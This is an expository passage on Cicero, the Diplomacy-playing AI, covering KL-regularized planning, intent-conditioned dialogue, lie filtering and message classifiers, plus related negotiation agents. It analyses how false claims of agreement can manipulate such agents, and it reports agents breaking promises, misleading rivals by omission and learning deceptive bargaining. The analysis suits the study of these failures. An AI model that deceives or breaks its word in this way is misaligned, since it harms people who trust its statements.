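The first term is the player's expected share of the final score when the others use policies π₋ᵢ. The second is a penalty for departing from the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as πᵢ favours actions that τᵢ makes unlikely. For example, a policy that always plays an action with an anchor probability of 5% has a divergence of log 20, or about 3. λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

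Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In round t, it estimates the value Q(a) of each action against the other players' current policies and computes

π′(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

In words, it takes the probability that a person would choose the action, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then averages the new policy with those from earlier rounds:

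πᵗ = ((t − 1)/t) πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/t) π′.

If one action is worth λ more than another, piKL multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. When λ is very large, piKL stays very close to the imitation policy, and when λ is near zero, it picks the action with the highest value.

### From one λ to several

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced piKL to build agents that play well and still play like people. They tested it in Diplomacy without dialogue. With λ at 0.1, the planner predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and scored about 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With λ at 0.001, it predicted human orders less accurately, but it beat planners without an anchor on both prediction and score.

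They also proved two results about λ. The first is that, in the long run, the divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If the reward is a share of the score, this limit is 3.3 for λ = 0.3 and 333 for λ = 0.003. Always playing an action to which the anchor gives a one-in-a-million probability has a divergence of only 13.8, so a limit of 333 does almost nothing to keep the agent near human play. The second result is that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies approach a Nash equilibrium with an error proportional to λ. Lowering λ therefore makes an agent harder to exploit in such games but less predictable to human partners.

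In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the single λ with a range of values. Their algorithm, DiL-piKL, draws each player's λ at random from a range in every round, as if the player might be any of several types. Their agent Diplodocus used values from 0.0001 to 0.1 to predict players' moves and 0.0001 to choose its own, except on the first turn, when it chose with larger values to vary its openings.

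Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. Its two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the score over 50 games each. A program trained as a best reply to the cloned policy averaged 23%, and one trained by self-play without human data averaged 13%. The standard errors were about four points, so the first three scores are too close to distinguish. But in games among a mixed population of programs, where the standard errors were about one point, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and the best-reply program 18%. In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people make fewer terrible moves than a cloned policy does, so a program that has learned to wait for such moves does worse against people.

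### How Cicero plans a turn

Cicero added dialogue to this method. To predict the other players, it uses six values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before. A player with a high λ does what people usually do after a similar conversation. A player with a low λ breaks an agreement when it would gain more by doing something else. Since each player's type is unknown, Bakhtin and colleagues wanted moves that would work well against both.

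Conversations are private, so Cicero plans with one opponent at a time. If it is playing Italy and has told Austria about a move to Venice, its prediction for France must not react to that message. For each pair, it runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL while a policy that ignores dialogue moves the other five players. It then combines the predictions into 1,000 sampled sets of moves for its opponents, weighted to reflect how players tend to coordinate, and chooses the orders a with the highest

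u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

The value is small here because Cicero's own move should be a good reply to the prediction, even where most people in its position would have chosen something worse. The prediction itself should match what a person would do, including the person's mistakes.

When Cicero predicts the other players, it also draws its own λ from the wide range, because they don't know that it will play with a small one. This assumption suits anonymous games. A player who knew that they were facing Cicero and that it plays with a small λ could expect it to follow its interests more closely than the planner assumes.

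The builders also scale the range of λ to the position, multiplying λ by about 1 when estimates of the final score typically vary by 5 percentage points and by about 2 when the estimates vary by 10. They did this because people seemed less sensitive to small differences when the outcome was more uncertain. On the first turn they multiply λ by a further 10, which gives more varied openings.

### Norway or Belgium, with a planner

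After Russia's false thanks, the imitation policy gave England's convoy to Belgium a probability of 0.85. Suppose it gave Norway 0.05, and ignore the scaling. The conversation then favours Belgium by

λ(log 0.85 − log 0.05) = λ log 17 = 2.83λ.

With λ at 0.003, this is 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points of the total score. Cicero stays with Norway if it estimates that Norway is worth more than Belgium by a larger margin than that. With λ at 0.3, the margin would have to exceed 85 points, so the false thanks would determine the move in practically any position.

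The false thanks carry about a sixth of the weight of one supply centre. Suppose a game ends with England and five other players on five centres each and a seventh player on four. England gets 15.1% of the score. If it had lost one centre to the smallest player, it would have got 9.6%, so the centre is worth about 5.4 percentage points.

The next table uses the same anchor, with Norway assumed to be worth 3 points more than Belgium. It gives the advantage Norway needs at each λ and the probability piKL would assign to Norway if these were the only two possible moves and the other players' moves were fixed.

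| λ | Advantage Norway needs (points) | Chance of Norway when it is worth 3 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.28 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0031 | 0.89 | 99.9% |
| 0.0098 | 2.8 | 56% |
| 0.031 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 0.096 | 27 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 6% |

The six chances average 47%. A planner predicting another player's move as England would therefore give the thanks nearly even odds of working, but when Cicero chooses its own move as England, it takes Norway.

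### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of the planner responding to dialogue. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would gain by stopping. It proposes a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. The researchers then compare three possible replies.

In the first example, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France, played by Cicero, moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

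In the second case, England refuses because it expects to be betrayed. Cicero estimates a roughly 90% chance that England will attack. Cicero keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third, England agrees on the condition that France also move its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. The planner rejects this because leaving Kiel and Holland would expose France too much. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps armies on the coast to defend.

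The imitation model causes most of the difference between the first two replies, since it has learned how people act after accepting or refusing a truce. The third reply shows the planner's effect, because Cicero receives a friendly message asking for a bad move and agrees only to the part it can safely accept. However, England openly asks for this move and doesn't pretend that France has already agreed to it, so the example doesn't test how Cicero responds to false thanks.

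A dishonest England could send the same first reply, and Cicero would still move its armies inland. The planner accounts for deceit only by estimating whether England would gain from breaking the truce, and here it still predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw.

### Where the values come from

Planning protects Cicero only as far as its estimates of u are accurate. Human games provide limited data for these estimates, because webDiplomacy supplied only about 100,000 final results, and each is weak evidence about any one position in the middle of a game. Self-play can supply many more games, but programs that learn only from each other may develop ways of cooperating that people don't use.

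Cicero's builders therefore anchored self-play to human behaviour. The program played against itself and repeatedly improved its policy with a simplified form of piKL, using a λ of 0.03 and a human-imitation anchor that stayed fixed throughout training. A value network learned to predict the final scores that this style of play produced.

The self-play games had no messages because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the anchor covered all seven players' moves jointly. If people often arrange for Germany to support a French attack, the two moves often appear together in the logs, and the joint anchor preserves that correlation in self-play.

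Bakhtin and colleagues tested the resulting value network inside a planning agent. Against six agents that coordinated their moves, the planner scored 55%, compared with 45% to 47% using three other value networks. In a population of agents that moved independently, it scored 22%, while a planner using a network trained on the assumption of independent play scored 26%. The network's estimates are thus better for players who coordinate as people do.

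### How far planning removes the weakness

Bakhtin and colleagues end the caption to the Norway and Belgium example by stating that planning "eliminates this weakness", but they don't report what Cicero itself did after the false thanks, or how often such messages worked over many positions. Apart from the truce example, their only support is the indirect evidence that an opponent gained almost nothing by sending Cicero more messages.

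Under the selection rule, the anchor gave Norway 0.94 and Belgium at most 0.06 before the thanks, which favours Norway by at least 0.8 points at λ = 0.003. Afterwards, it favours Belgium by 0.85. The message can therefore still change Cicero's move if the two convoys are nearly equal in value. Belgium is worth as much as Norway if the army gets there, so it's quite possible that England would still have gone to Belgium. The planner does limit what England can lose by the false claim, at least by its own estimates.

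Errors in those estimates weaken the limit. Suppose that leaving Paris would lose France 5 points, but the value network estimates a loss of 0.5. With anchor odds of 17 to 1 in favour of leaving, the dialogue is worth 0.85 points, which is more than the estimated loss, so France leaves. Such errors may be rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who can practise against Cicero can look for the positions where they occur.

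An opponent can also manipulate Cicero's predictions of other players' moves, rather than its beliefs about what it has agreed to. Russia might leave out the thanks and tell England that Russia will take Norway with overwhelming support. If Cicero, playing England, believes this, Norway looks like a worse move, and the small λ on Cicero's own move offers no protection. Cicero uses a wide range of λ for its predictions, so messages can change them a lot. A planner may therefore stop an agent from believing false reports of its own agreements and still leave it open to lies about other players' plans.

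The conversation also influences which moves Cicero considers. For each player, Cicero collects up to 60 sets of orders, half from the dialogue-based anchor and half from the policy that ignores dialogue. It keeps the 35 to which the anchor assigns the highest probability. If a message lowers the anchor's probability for the best move enough, Cicero discards that move before choosing. Norway at 5% would stay on the list, but a good but unusual defence might be dropped in a large position with many plausible sets of orders.

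Researchers could test these possibilities by training a program to win supply centres from a fixed copy of Cicero using both messages and moves, much as Gray and colleagues did with the cloned policy. Without such an attack, the published results are strong evidence about false thanks when a clearly better move is available, but much weaker evidence about manipulation in general.

### What the agent's own word is worth

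Suppose England really did promise Russia to go to Belgium, and the anchor gives the same 0.85 and 0.05. Cicero will still break the promise if it expects to gain more than 0.85 points by going to Norway. The planner receives only the anchor's probabilities, which don't show whether England made the promise or Russia invented it, so the planner discounts true agreements as much as false ones.

Making the promise firmer adds little to its weight in planning. If the anchor gave probability 0.99 to keeping the promise and 0.01 to breaking it, the promise would be worth 0.003 × log 99, or 1.4 points, still well below a supply centre. The promise therefore does little more than decide between moves of similar value. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly write that, despite the small λ, Cicero prefers the move that fits the dialogue when several have similar predicted values.

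Raising λ would give promises more weight. For a promise that produced odds of 17 to 1 to carry as much weight as one centre, λ would have to be about 0.019, roughly six times its actual value. But a false claim that produced the same odds would then carry that weight too.

A person has another reason to keep promises: a betrayed ally may turn hostile. Cicero's value network takes the board and recent orders as input but no messages, so it can't distinguish a betrayal from a surprise attack on someone who had been promised nothing. Cicero also doesn't model how its messages will affect a relationship over later turns. Suppose that breaking a promise gains 2 points now but loses 6 later because the alliance ends. A careful person would keep the promise. If the value network doesn't account for the later loss, Cicero compares the gain of 2 points with a penalty of 0.85 and breaks the promise.

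Cicero's predictions can make this worse because Cicero assumes that other players think it might have a high λ, and so might well do what it said. The planner can then find moves that profit from this trust, although Cicero will choose its move with a low λ. How often this leads to broken promises also depends on Cicero's messages, which it bases on the moves it currently plans to make.

A planner could avoid the trade-off by treating real commitments separately. It might keep the small λ for the conversation as a whole and subtract a fixed penalty, say 5 points, from the value of any move that breaks a promise the agent made. Russia's false thanks would carry no such penalty. Finding the promises would be difficult. With a parser as error-prone as the one Wongkamjan and colleagues used, the planner would sometimes penalize the agent for breaking promises it never made.

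### Training on the outcome of a conversation

piKL leaves the wording of messages to an imitation model and plans only the moves. Reinforcement learning can instead train the words themselves for what they achieve. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, give the example of a travel agent. A language model that imitates travel agents tends to produce a plausible itinerary at once. An agent that wants the customer to accept the itinerary would first ask what the customer enjoys.

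They use a language model to write the training conversations. The model first invents different kinds of customer. It then writes conversations with each kind, some in which the agent succeeds and some in which it fails, and revises them so that customers don't reveal everything at once. A second stage learns from these conversations how likely each possible next token is to lead to success, and changes the language model's probabilities to

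π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Here s is the conversation so far, a is the next token, Q is the expected outcome after choosing that token, and V is the expected outcome of the conversation as it stands. V is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, leaving piKL's update with β in place of 1/λ. Both methods start from human-like behaviour and shift it towards higher value, but piKL assigns values to the moves of a single turn, while Hong and colleagues' method assigns values to tokens based on how the whole conversation is expected to end.

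In a study with human users, Hong and colleagues found that agents trained this way could do significantly better than much larger language models that were only given instructions. The tasks, which included teaching a concept and finding out a person's preferences, tested whether an agent can pursue a goal through conversation, not whether it can resist a partner who lies.

The method could help with false claims if the imagined conversations contained them. A builder could include customers who falsely claim that the agent has already promised a discount, and mark the conversations where the agent gives in as failures. Training on these outcomes would teach the agent to check such claims instead of giving in, as it would learn to do by copying the conversations. But if nobody thinks to include such customers, the agent gets no more practice with them than an imitation agent does.

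Whether the agent learns to keep its promises depends on when the reward comes. If it comes at the end of the conversation, an agent that satisfies a customer by promising a refund gets the full reward even if the refund never arrives. The same training can also reward deception, as when Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent learned to say "I agree" before making a different offer.

Later work still rewards outcomes but changes how the agent practises. Liu and colleagues' buyer, for example, practised against a seller model instead of learning from imagined conversations. Its reward discourages it from accepting a bad deal, but covers only the price. To teach the agent to honour an agreement, the training would have to continue after the deal is made and include what each side did next.

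## Conditioning messages on an intended action

piKL chooses Cicero's moves, but a language model trained on human messages still writes its words. If that model couldn't see the chosen moves, Cicero might promise France a fleet that it already planned to send elsewhere. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore made the planned moves part of the dialogue model's input, and called them the intent of the message.

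### What counts as an intent

The intent of a message is the set of moves its sender and recipient would most probably make, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. For the message "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the researchers took the intent to include an order moving the army in Munich to Burgundy. An intent contains only orders, not the reasons for them.

Cicero's dialogue model learns p(y | x, z), the probability of message y given the situation x and the intent z. During play, the planner sets z and can thereby steer what the model writes. The builders considered richer intents that would also specify the tone of the message, the moves of third parties, or which moves to discuss. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to extract from human messages, harder for a planner to choose, and more likely to take the model outside its training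 data.

### Why the real orders make poor labels

The webDiplomacy logs contain orders but no intents, so the builders had to label the intent of every message themselves. The obvious label, the orders that the two players went on to give, is wrong when later messages change the plan or when the sender is lying.

The paper illustrates a change of plans with a short exchange. England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has an army in Belgium. England asks whether France would like the fleet to support Belgium. France says no, because the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The final orders are about Holland, which nobody had mentioned when England asked its question, so the right label for the question is that the fleet supports the army in Belgium and the army stays there.

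Lies in the transcripts do more damage. Suppose 100 players write "I'll support you into Belgium", and 90 of them do so while 10 attack. If the labels are the players' real orders, ten of these promises are labeled with a plan to attack. The dialogue model would learn from them to promise support when Cicero's planner chose an attack. If the labels instead match what the messages say, all 100 promises are labeled with a plan to support, and the model learns to promise support when that is the plan. The choice of labels therefore strongly affects whether the finished agent lies.

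### How the builders made the labels

The builders trained a second model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation. They started from a model already trained to predict Diplomacy messages and trained it further only on turns in which the players seemed truthful.

To label a message, the builders cut the conversation off right after it, so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the intent model's predictions. To predict the sender's orders, the model used everything the sender had written or received up to that point. To predict the recipient's orders, it used only the messages between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else. The builders then added a line from each player to the other: "I've entered those orders." The label was the orders the model predicted, up to and including the next round of moves.

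They labelled the whole training set of about 12.9 million messages this way and trained the dialogue model on the result. They excluded suspected lies only from the intent model's training data, so the dialogue model still trained on false promises of support, normally labelled with support as the intended action.

### The lie score

Nobody had marked the lies in the logs, so the builders looked for turns after which a player would be likely to complain. They defined a lie score for each turn as

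L = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ).

Here Dₜ is the dialogue of turn t and sₜ₊₁ is the position at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see what the others did. The sum runs over a list of messages m, such as "you lied to me last turn". A dialogue model trained without intents gives the probability that player i would send each message to player j. The score is the total for the pair of players with the most likely accusation.

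If Austria promises Germany peace and then takes Munich, the model might give a probability of one in 100,000 that a message from Germany to Austria begins with one of the listed accusations. If Austria had kept its word, the probability might be one in ten million. Both numbers are tiny because a message can begin in many other ways, but the builders only needed them to rank the turns. They removed the 5% with the highest probabilities.

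The score measures likely grievance, so it can't distinguish a lie from an honest promise the player later abandoned. This matters little here, because in both cases the final orders are a poor guide to what the message meant. Lies the victim never discovers are a bigger problem. If each turn contains 20 messages and each message has an independent 4% chance of being a lie, 56% of turns will contain at least one lie. A 5% cut would leave most of those turns in the data. The "truthful" subset therefore probably has fewer blatant betrayals but still contains many lies, though many of these may have nothing to do with orders.

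### How well the labels fit

The share of correct predictions on the 194 hand-labelled messages rose with each improvement to the intent model:

| Intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Started from a dialogue model | 87% |
| With the inserted lines of agreement | 93% |
| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% |

The last step corrected about eight messages. Adding it earlier might have changed how much it helped. The test also checks only the orders a message refers to, while an intent covers all of both players' units for the current turn and the next.

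### A useful false claim of agreement

The message "I've entered those orders" is itself a false claim of agreement. It shifts the intent model's prediction through the same correlation that led England to move its army to Belgium after Russia's false thanks.

The builders exploited this correlation because they wanted to predict what two players would do if both went along with a message, and a model that treats every sign of agreement as sincere does this well. England has a different problem, because it must choose its orders when nobody has agreed to anything.

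Without the inserted lines, many proposals would have received the wrong label. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, people adopted only 21% of the moves that others suggested, so the most probable orders after a proposal are often the ones the recipient would have given anyway. The inserted lines make the labels depart slightly from the definition of an intent, which is what would happen if the conversation stopped. The labels instead describe what would happen if it ended in agreement.

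This also affects how a builder could repair the imitation policy. Training the intent model on false thanks inserted at random would make such messages less likely to mislead it, but would also make it worse at labelling. Cicero's planner takes its anchor policy from a separate model, so a builder could train only that model on the false thanks.

### Writing from the planner's moves

During play, Cicero's own part of the intent for the current turn is the move its planner has chosen. In one of the paper's examples, England proposes that both players move to the English Channel, so that neither gets in. France refuses because its fleet has to guard the Mid-Atlantic against Italy. The planner then chooses to move England's fleet from London to the North Sea, and the dialogue model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." Unlike the imitation agent's promise to France about Belgium, this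 message matches a planned order.

Cicero chooses the recipient's part differently. It keeps only moves that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of the intents that people express. It then picks the move with the highest expected score for Cicero. If no move passes both tests, it uses the most probable intent from the imitation model.

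Suppose Cicero plays England, and the planner expects France to hold its position with probability 60%, to support an English attack with 10%, and to retreat with 2%. Retreating falls below the 6% cut-off, so Cicero rules it out even though England would most prefer it. If people in this position often discuss both remaining moves, Cicero picks the support, and its message will probably ask for it. Cicero tends to talk about the best move it could plausibly get from France, which may not be the move it expects.

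Cicero plans only the current turn's moves. For later turns, an imitation model takes those moves as given and predicts the most probable moves up to the next round. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, since the future position is uncertain anyway. So a promise such as "I'll help you into Denmark in the autumn" still comes from imitation rather than a planned move, even when the same message describes this turn's moves honestly.

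Cicero's intent can change even for the current turn, because Cicero recomputes it after every message and plays the latest version. A promise that was honest when Cicero sent it can therefore be false by the deadline.

### What intents changed in the messages

The two experts who rated the dialogue model's messages in 126 positions were authors of the paper. They had picked the positions themselves, as interesting ones, from human games outside the training data. They knew that every message came from a model but not which model had written it. The ratings are percentages of unfiltered messages:

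| What the model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.90 | 76.19 | 20.64 | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.13 | 83.33 | 29.37 | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.30 | 92.86 | 37.30 | 7.70 |

Adding intents reduced the number of messages that failed the plan test from 21 to 9. If the ratings are independent, that difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With intents, four more messages fitted the board and ten more were of high quality, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance in 126 positions.

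The fall in perplexity from 7.94 to 7.70 applies to every token, so it compounds over a message. If the person's actual message is 20 tokens long, it becomes (7.94/7.70)²⁰, or about 1.85, times as probable. Some of that gain comes from labels that the builders derived from the message itself.

The ratings are better evidence for intents than the games against imitation agents, in which the version without intents also had no filters.

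Nine of the 126 messages still failed the plan test, although the model had the plan in its input. Training on labels makes the model likely to follow an intent but does not guarantee that it will.

### Why the moves stay exposed

Intents make an agent's messages depend on its planned move, but a false claim of agreement in a message it receives can influence the move itself. Suppose Russia thanks England for agreeing to go to Belgium, though England never agreed, and the two convoys are so close in value that this message changes the planner's choice. Belgium becomes the intent, and England truthfully tells Russia that its army is going there.

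Intents may still help indirectly when the planner stays with the Norway convoy. A dialogue model conditioned on that intent should be less likely to answer Russia's thanks with "No problem", which would support the false claim, and might correct Russia instead.

An agent without a planner could also use intents, by drawing its orders from the imitation policy and then writing messages to fit them. If it kept those orders whatever anyone said, it would seldom break a promise and nobody could talk it out of a move, but it couldn't negotiate. If it redrew them after each incoming message, it could negotiate, but Russia's thanks would again give Belgium a probability of 85%, and a new draw could contradict an earlier promise. Protection from manipulation therefore has to come from how the agent chooses its moves.

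### Telling an enemy the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on its real plan so that it would be as honest and as good at coordinating as possible. As a result, Cicero may reveal the plan to the player it is about to attack, for example by naming the target territory. They relied on a filter to catch the worst of these leaks.

Hostile intents also take the dialogue model outside its training data, because players rarely tell a victim about a planned attack. The labelling method makes such examples even rarer. When a player in the logs promised support and then attacked, the method normally labelled the message with the promised support. During play, the planner may supply an attack on Russia as the intent for a message to Russia, a combination the model was almost never trained on.

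In one of the paper's examples, England intended to convoy an army to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. The dialogue model mentioned both moves to Germany, but to Russia it wrote only about Norway: "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" It wrote the same message to Russia when England instead intended to take Norway and help France into Belgium, with no move to the Barents Sea. The message fits both plans, but under the hostile one it misleads Russia by leaving out the attack. Intent conditioning discourages Cicero from stating false moves but doesn't require it to disclose everything it plans to do.

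The intent also omits the reasons for a move. If Cicero tells Italy that it is moving a fleet to guard against France, the planner supplied the move, but the dialogue model supplied the explanation, probably because people often give it. The explanation could be false even if Cicero makes the move. The researchers acknowledge that their intents give Cicero little control over explanations, questions or the strategic release of information. Intents also omit long-term relations between players. "I'm sorry about last year" and "You had it coming" can have the same intent if the two players' orders are the same, although an ally would react very differently to them.

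### Strategy and wording in a price negotiation

Cicero belongs to a long line of systems that separate what to say from how to say it. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to haggling. They collected 6,682 conversations in which paid workers bargained over goods from real Craigslist advertisements. The buyer had a private target price, and both sides could see the listed price.

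Their agent has three parts. A parser uses keyword rules to turn each message into a short code, which they call a coarse dialogue act, so "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). A manager chooses the next code using only the previous codes and the details of the sale. Given the whole conversation, a generator then finds a suitable human sentence in a database and fills in the price.

The researchers measured success by a utility that is 1 at a side's own target price and 0 halfway between the two targets, with the listed price as the seller's target. For a television listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $192, halfway is $233.50, so a sale at $225 gives the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. People who had talked to the agents also rated how human their partner seemed, from 1 to 5:

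| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Imitation of words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Imitation of codes | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Imitation of codes, with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning on words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning on codes | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

The imitation agent that copied codes got better prices than the one that copied words, although both learned from the same conversations. The word-level agent agreed too readily because phrases such as "I can do that" are common in negotiations. In one conversation over a $60 fitness tracker, it offered $52 and then accepted the full price. The code-level agent opened at $36 for the same item and settled at $49.

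The two agents trained to maximise utility (the last two rows) both reached 1.00, but evidently only because failed talks were left out. If each failure counts as −1, as it did during training, the code-level agent averages −0.56, compared with −0.11 for plain imitation of codes. It had practised against an imitation model that gave in after a few repetitions, whereas people became annoyed and left. Separating strategy from wording kept its language reasonable, while three sentences made up 81.6% of what the agent trained at the word level wrote. But the code-level agent still learned a strategy that worked only on an imitation model.

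The design may also help protect against false claims, though He and colleagues didn't test this. Under their published rules, the parser would probably pass "Thanks for agreeing to $150" to the manager as an ordinary offer of $150, because the message contains a new price and none of the listed words for agreement. The manager would then not receive the claim that it had agreed. Cicero's planner lacks this protection because its anchor policy takes the messages themselves as input. The protection is limited, however, because the parser treats words such as "great" and "deal" as signs of agreement, so an opponent who knew the rules could word a false claim to get through.

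A Craigslist sale also does not test whether an agent keeps its word, because the task ends once one side enters a price and the other accepts it. A Diplomacy player still has to submit orders after the talking stops. Cicero's intents describe those orders, while the codes describe only steps in the conversation.

### Written plans in language-model negotiators

Later systems apply the same separation to large language models. *AgreeMate* (2024) takes it directly from He and colleagues. In *FishBargain* (2025), which bargains for people selling second-hand goods online, one call to a language model picks the next bargaining action and another writes the reply. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the simulated negotiating partner's action and price are fixed before a language model puts them into words. The model is instructed to repeat the exact price and not to change the action. Because large language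 models can follow written instructions, the builders of these systems don't need millions of labelled messages to condition wording on a plan.

In *FishBargain*, however, the planner is a language model that reads the conversation. A buyer who falsely claims that the seller agreed to a discount could influence the plan before the system writes its reply, much as Russia influences England's anchor policy.

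Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement in *TradeWar*, a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. Their agent, TACTIC, first writes a structured intent with a product to focus on, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. Its messages must fit this intent, and before it signs a deal, a program checks that the terms are possible and consistent with the intent.

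Kong and colleagues added TACTIC's components one by one and measured an index of the country's economic health. The score was 51.6 with none of them, 55.3 with a memory of past deals and 59.0 once profiles of the opponents were added. Adding the planner that writes the intents raised it by 4.9 points to 63.9, and adding reflection on earlier results raised it to 68.8. Kong and colleagues warn that the effects of the earlier components may depend on the order in which they were added. All the agents that used a language model ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a stronger model might gain less from the extra structure. The gain comes from better deals, since signed terms take effect automatically in this simulation and a country can't ignore them.

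A written plan doesn't always lead to good bargaining. Cosentino and colleagues required agents to set out explicit packages of what they would give and what they would ask for in return, but this didn't improve the agents' bargaining. They take this as evidence that the main difficulty is turning knowledge of a partner into a sequence of offers, rather than a lack of structure. Cicero avoids this difficulty by choosing moves through a search over their estimated values.

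Some written plans could also guard against false claims. *PieArena* (2026) gives its negotiator a private record of each side's wishes and offers, updated before every message. The instructions forbid inventing facts and require the model to mark missing information as "not yet". An accurate record of this kind would show that England had not yet agreed to anything when Russia sent its thanks.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a system for testing language models on the full game, relies more heavily on such a record. After each round of negotiation, the model summarises what the players agreed, states its intended moves, and says whether it means to carry out the moves it agreed to. It no longer has the full conversation when it later writes its orders. The model states its intent after negotiating, whereas Cicero computes an intent before each message. If the summary correctly records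 that England never agreed to go to Belgium, Russia's false thanks may have little further effect. If the summary lists the move to Belgium as agreed, the model can't check this against the full conversation when it writes its orders. Inserting false thanks just before the model writes the summary, then reading the summary, would show which of these happens.

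## Filtering messages for consistency

Even with the planned moves in its input, Cicero's dialogue model sometimes contradicted the plan or described events that had never happened, and small error rates add up over a long game. Other programs therefore had to check each message before Cicero could send it.

### Classifiers trained on spoiled messages

A program needs examples to learn what a bad message looks like, and the webDiplomacy logs don't mark any. Bakhtin and colleagues made their own by spoiling human messages, or by having weaker models write replacements that were likely to be wrong:

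| How the builders made a bad message | Mistake it resembles |
|---|---|
| Swap one country or place for another, such as Picardy for Paris | Naming the wrong player or region |
| Delete one to three earlier messages from the conversation | A reply that doesn't follow from what came before |
| Blank out half of a message and have a model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation | Plausible details that are wrong |
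| Have a model write the message after seeing only a little of the conversation and no board | Ignorance of the position |
| Have that model finish a sentence that breaks off after "because" or "so that" | A bad explanation |
| Fill gaps in messages that contain numbers | Miscounting armies or centres by one or two |
| Fill gaps in messages that contain words like "can't" or "won't" | Saying the opposite of what is true |

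Suppose a player wrote "I'll support your army into Belgium", and the builders blank out "army" and "Belgium". The gap-filling model has learned how Diplomacy players talk but isn't given the board, so it may fill in "fleet" and "Norway". The result still sounds like a Diplomacy message, so a classifier that receives the board and the planned orders can recognise the mistake only by comparing the message with them. Training therefore pushes the classifier to make that comparison.

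The builders trained 16 classifiers on different mixtures of spoiled messages and showed them different amounts of the board and conversation. Each classifier estimates the probability that a message is nonsense, and Cicero rejects the message if any classifier's estimate exceeds its threshold. The builders chose the thresholds by trying random combinations on 1,448 messages from development games against people, which experts had labelled as sensible or not. On a further 362 labelled messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the 96 that were nonsense.

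The filters also rejected many good messages. The builders set the thresholds using 1,448 messages, 348 of which were nonsense. At those thresholds, the filters rejected 915 messages (63.2%), including 314 of the nonsense ones (90.2%) and about 601 of the 1,100 sensible ones. About 34 of the 533 messages that passed were nonsense, so filtering lowered the share of nonsense from 24% to about 6%. The share would probably be somewhat higher on new messages, because the builders had picked thresholds that worked well on these ones.

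In live games, the classifiers rejected 53% of candidate messages. Individual classifiers rejected between 0.8% and 19.7%, and these rates add up to 182%, so on average three or four classifiers flagged each rejected message.

A filter like this can favour bland messages, because a detailed plan for three armies has many more chances to be wrong than "ok" does. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the classifiers lowered the median message length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. A simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a word the dialogue model considered very improbable, reduced variety more. The team also added a rule against dull messages, which blocks a message of fewer than 20 characters if it would be the first to that player in the turn, or if the previous one was also that short. In a sample of 1,330 candidates, this rule rejected 10%,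 more than all the other simple rules combined.

### Checking a message against the planned move

A sensible message can still contradict what Cicero plans to do. To catch such messages, Cicero uses an action model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. The model estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the candidate message added to the conversation. If the message lowers that probability by more than a small margin, Cicero rejects it.

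Suppose England plans to convoy its army to Norway, and the action model gives this a probability of 60%. Adding "Fine, I'll go to Belgium" to the conversation might lower the probability to 10%, so Cicero would not send that message. "Norway looks good to me" would raise the probability, so it would pass the filter.

To set the margin, Bakhtin and colleagues used 1,013 messages from five games against people, of which experts had marked 20 as contradicting the plan. A randomly chosen contradiction scored worse than a randomly chosen other message 78% of the time. At the chosen margin, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and blocked 24% of the other messages:

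| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the plan | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Does not contradict the plan | 238 | 755 | 993 |
| Total | 251 | 762 | 1,013 |

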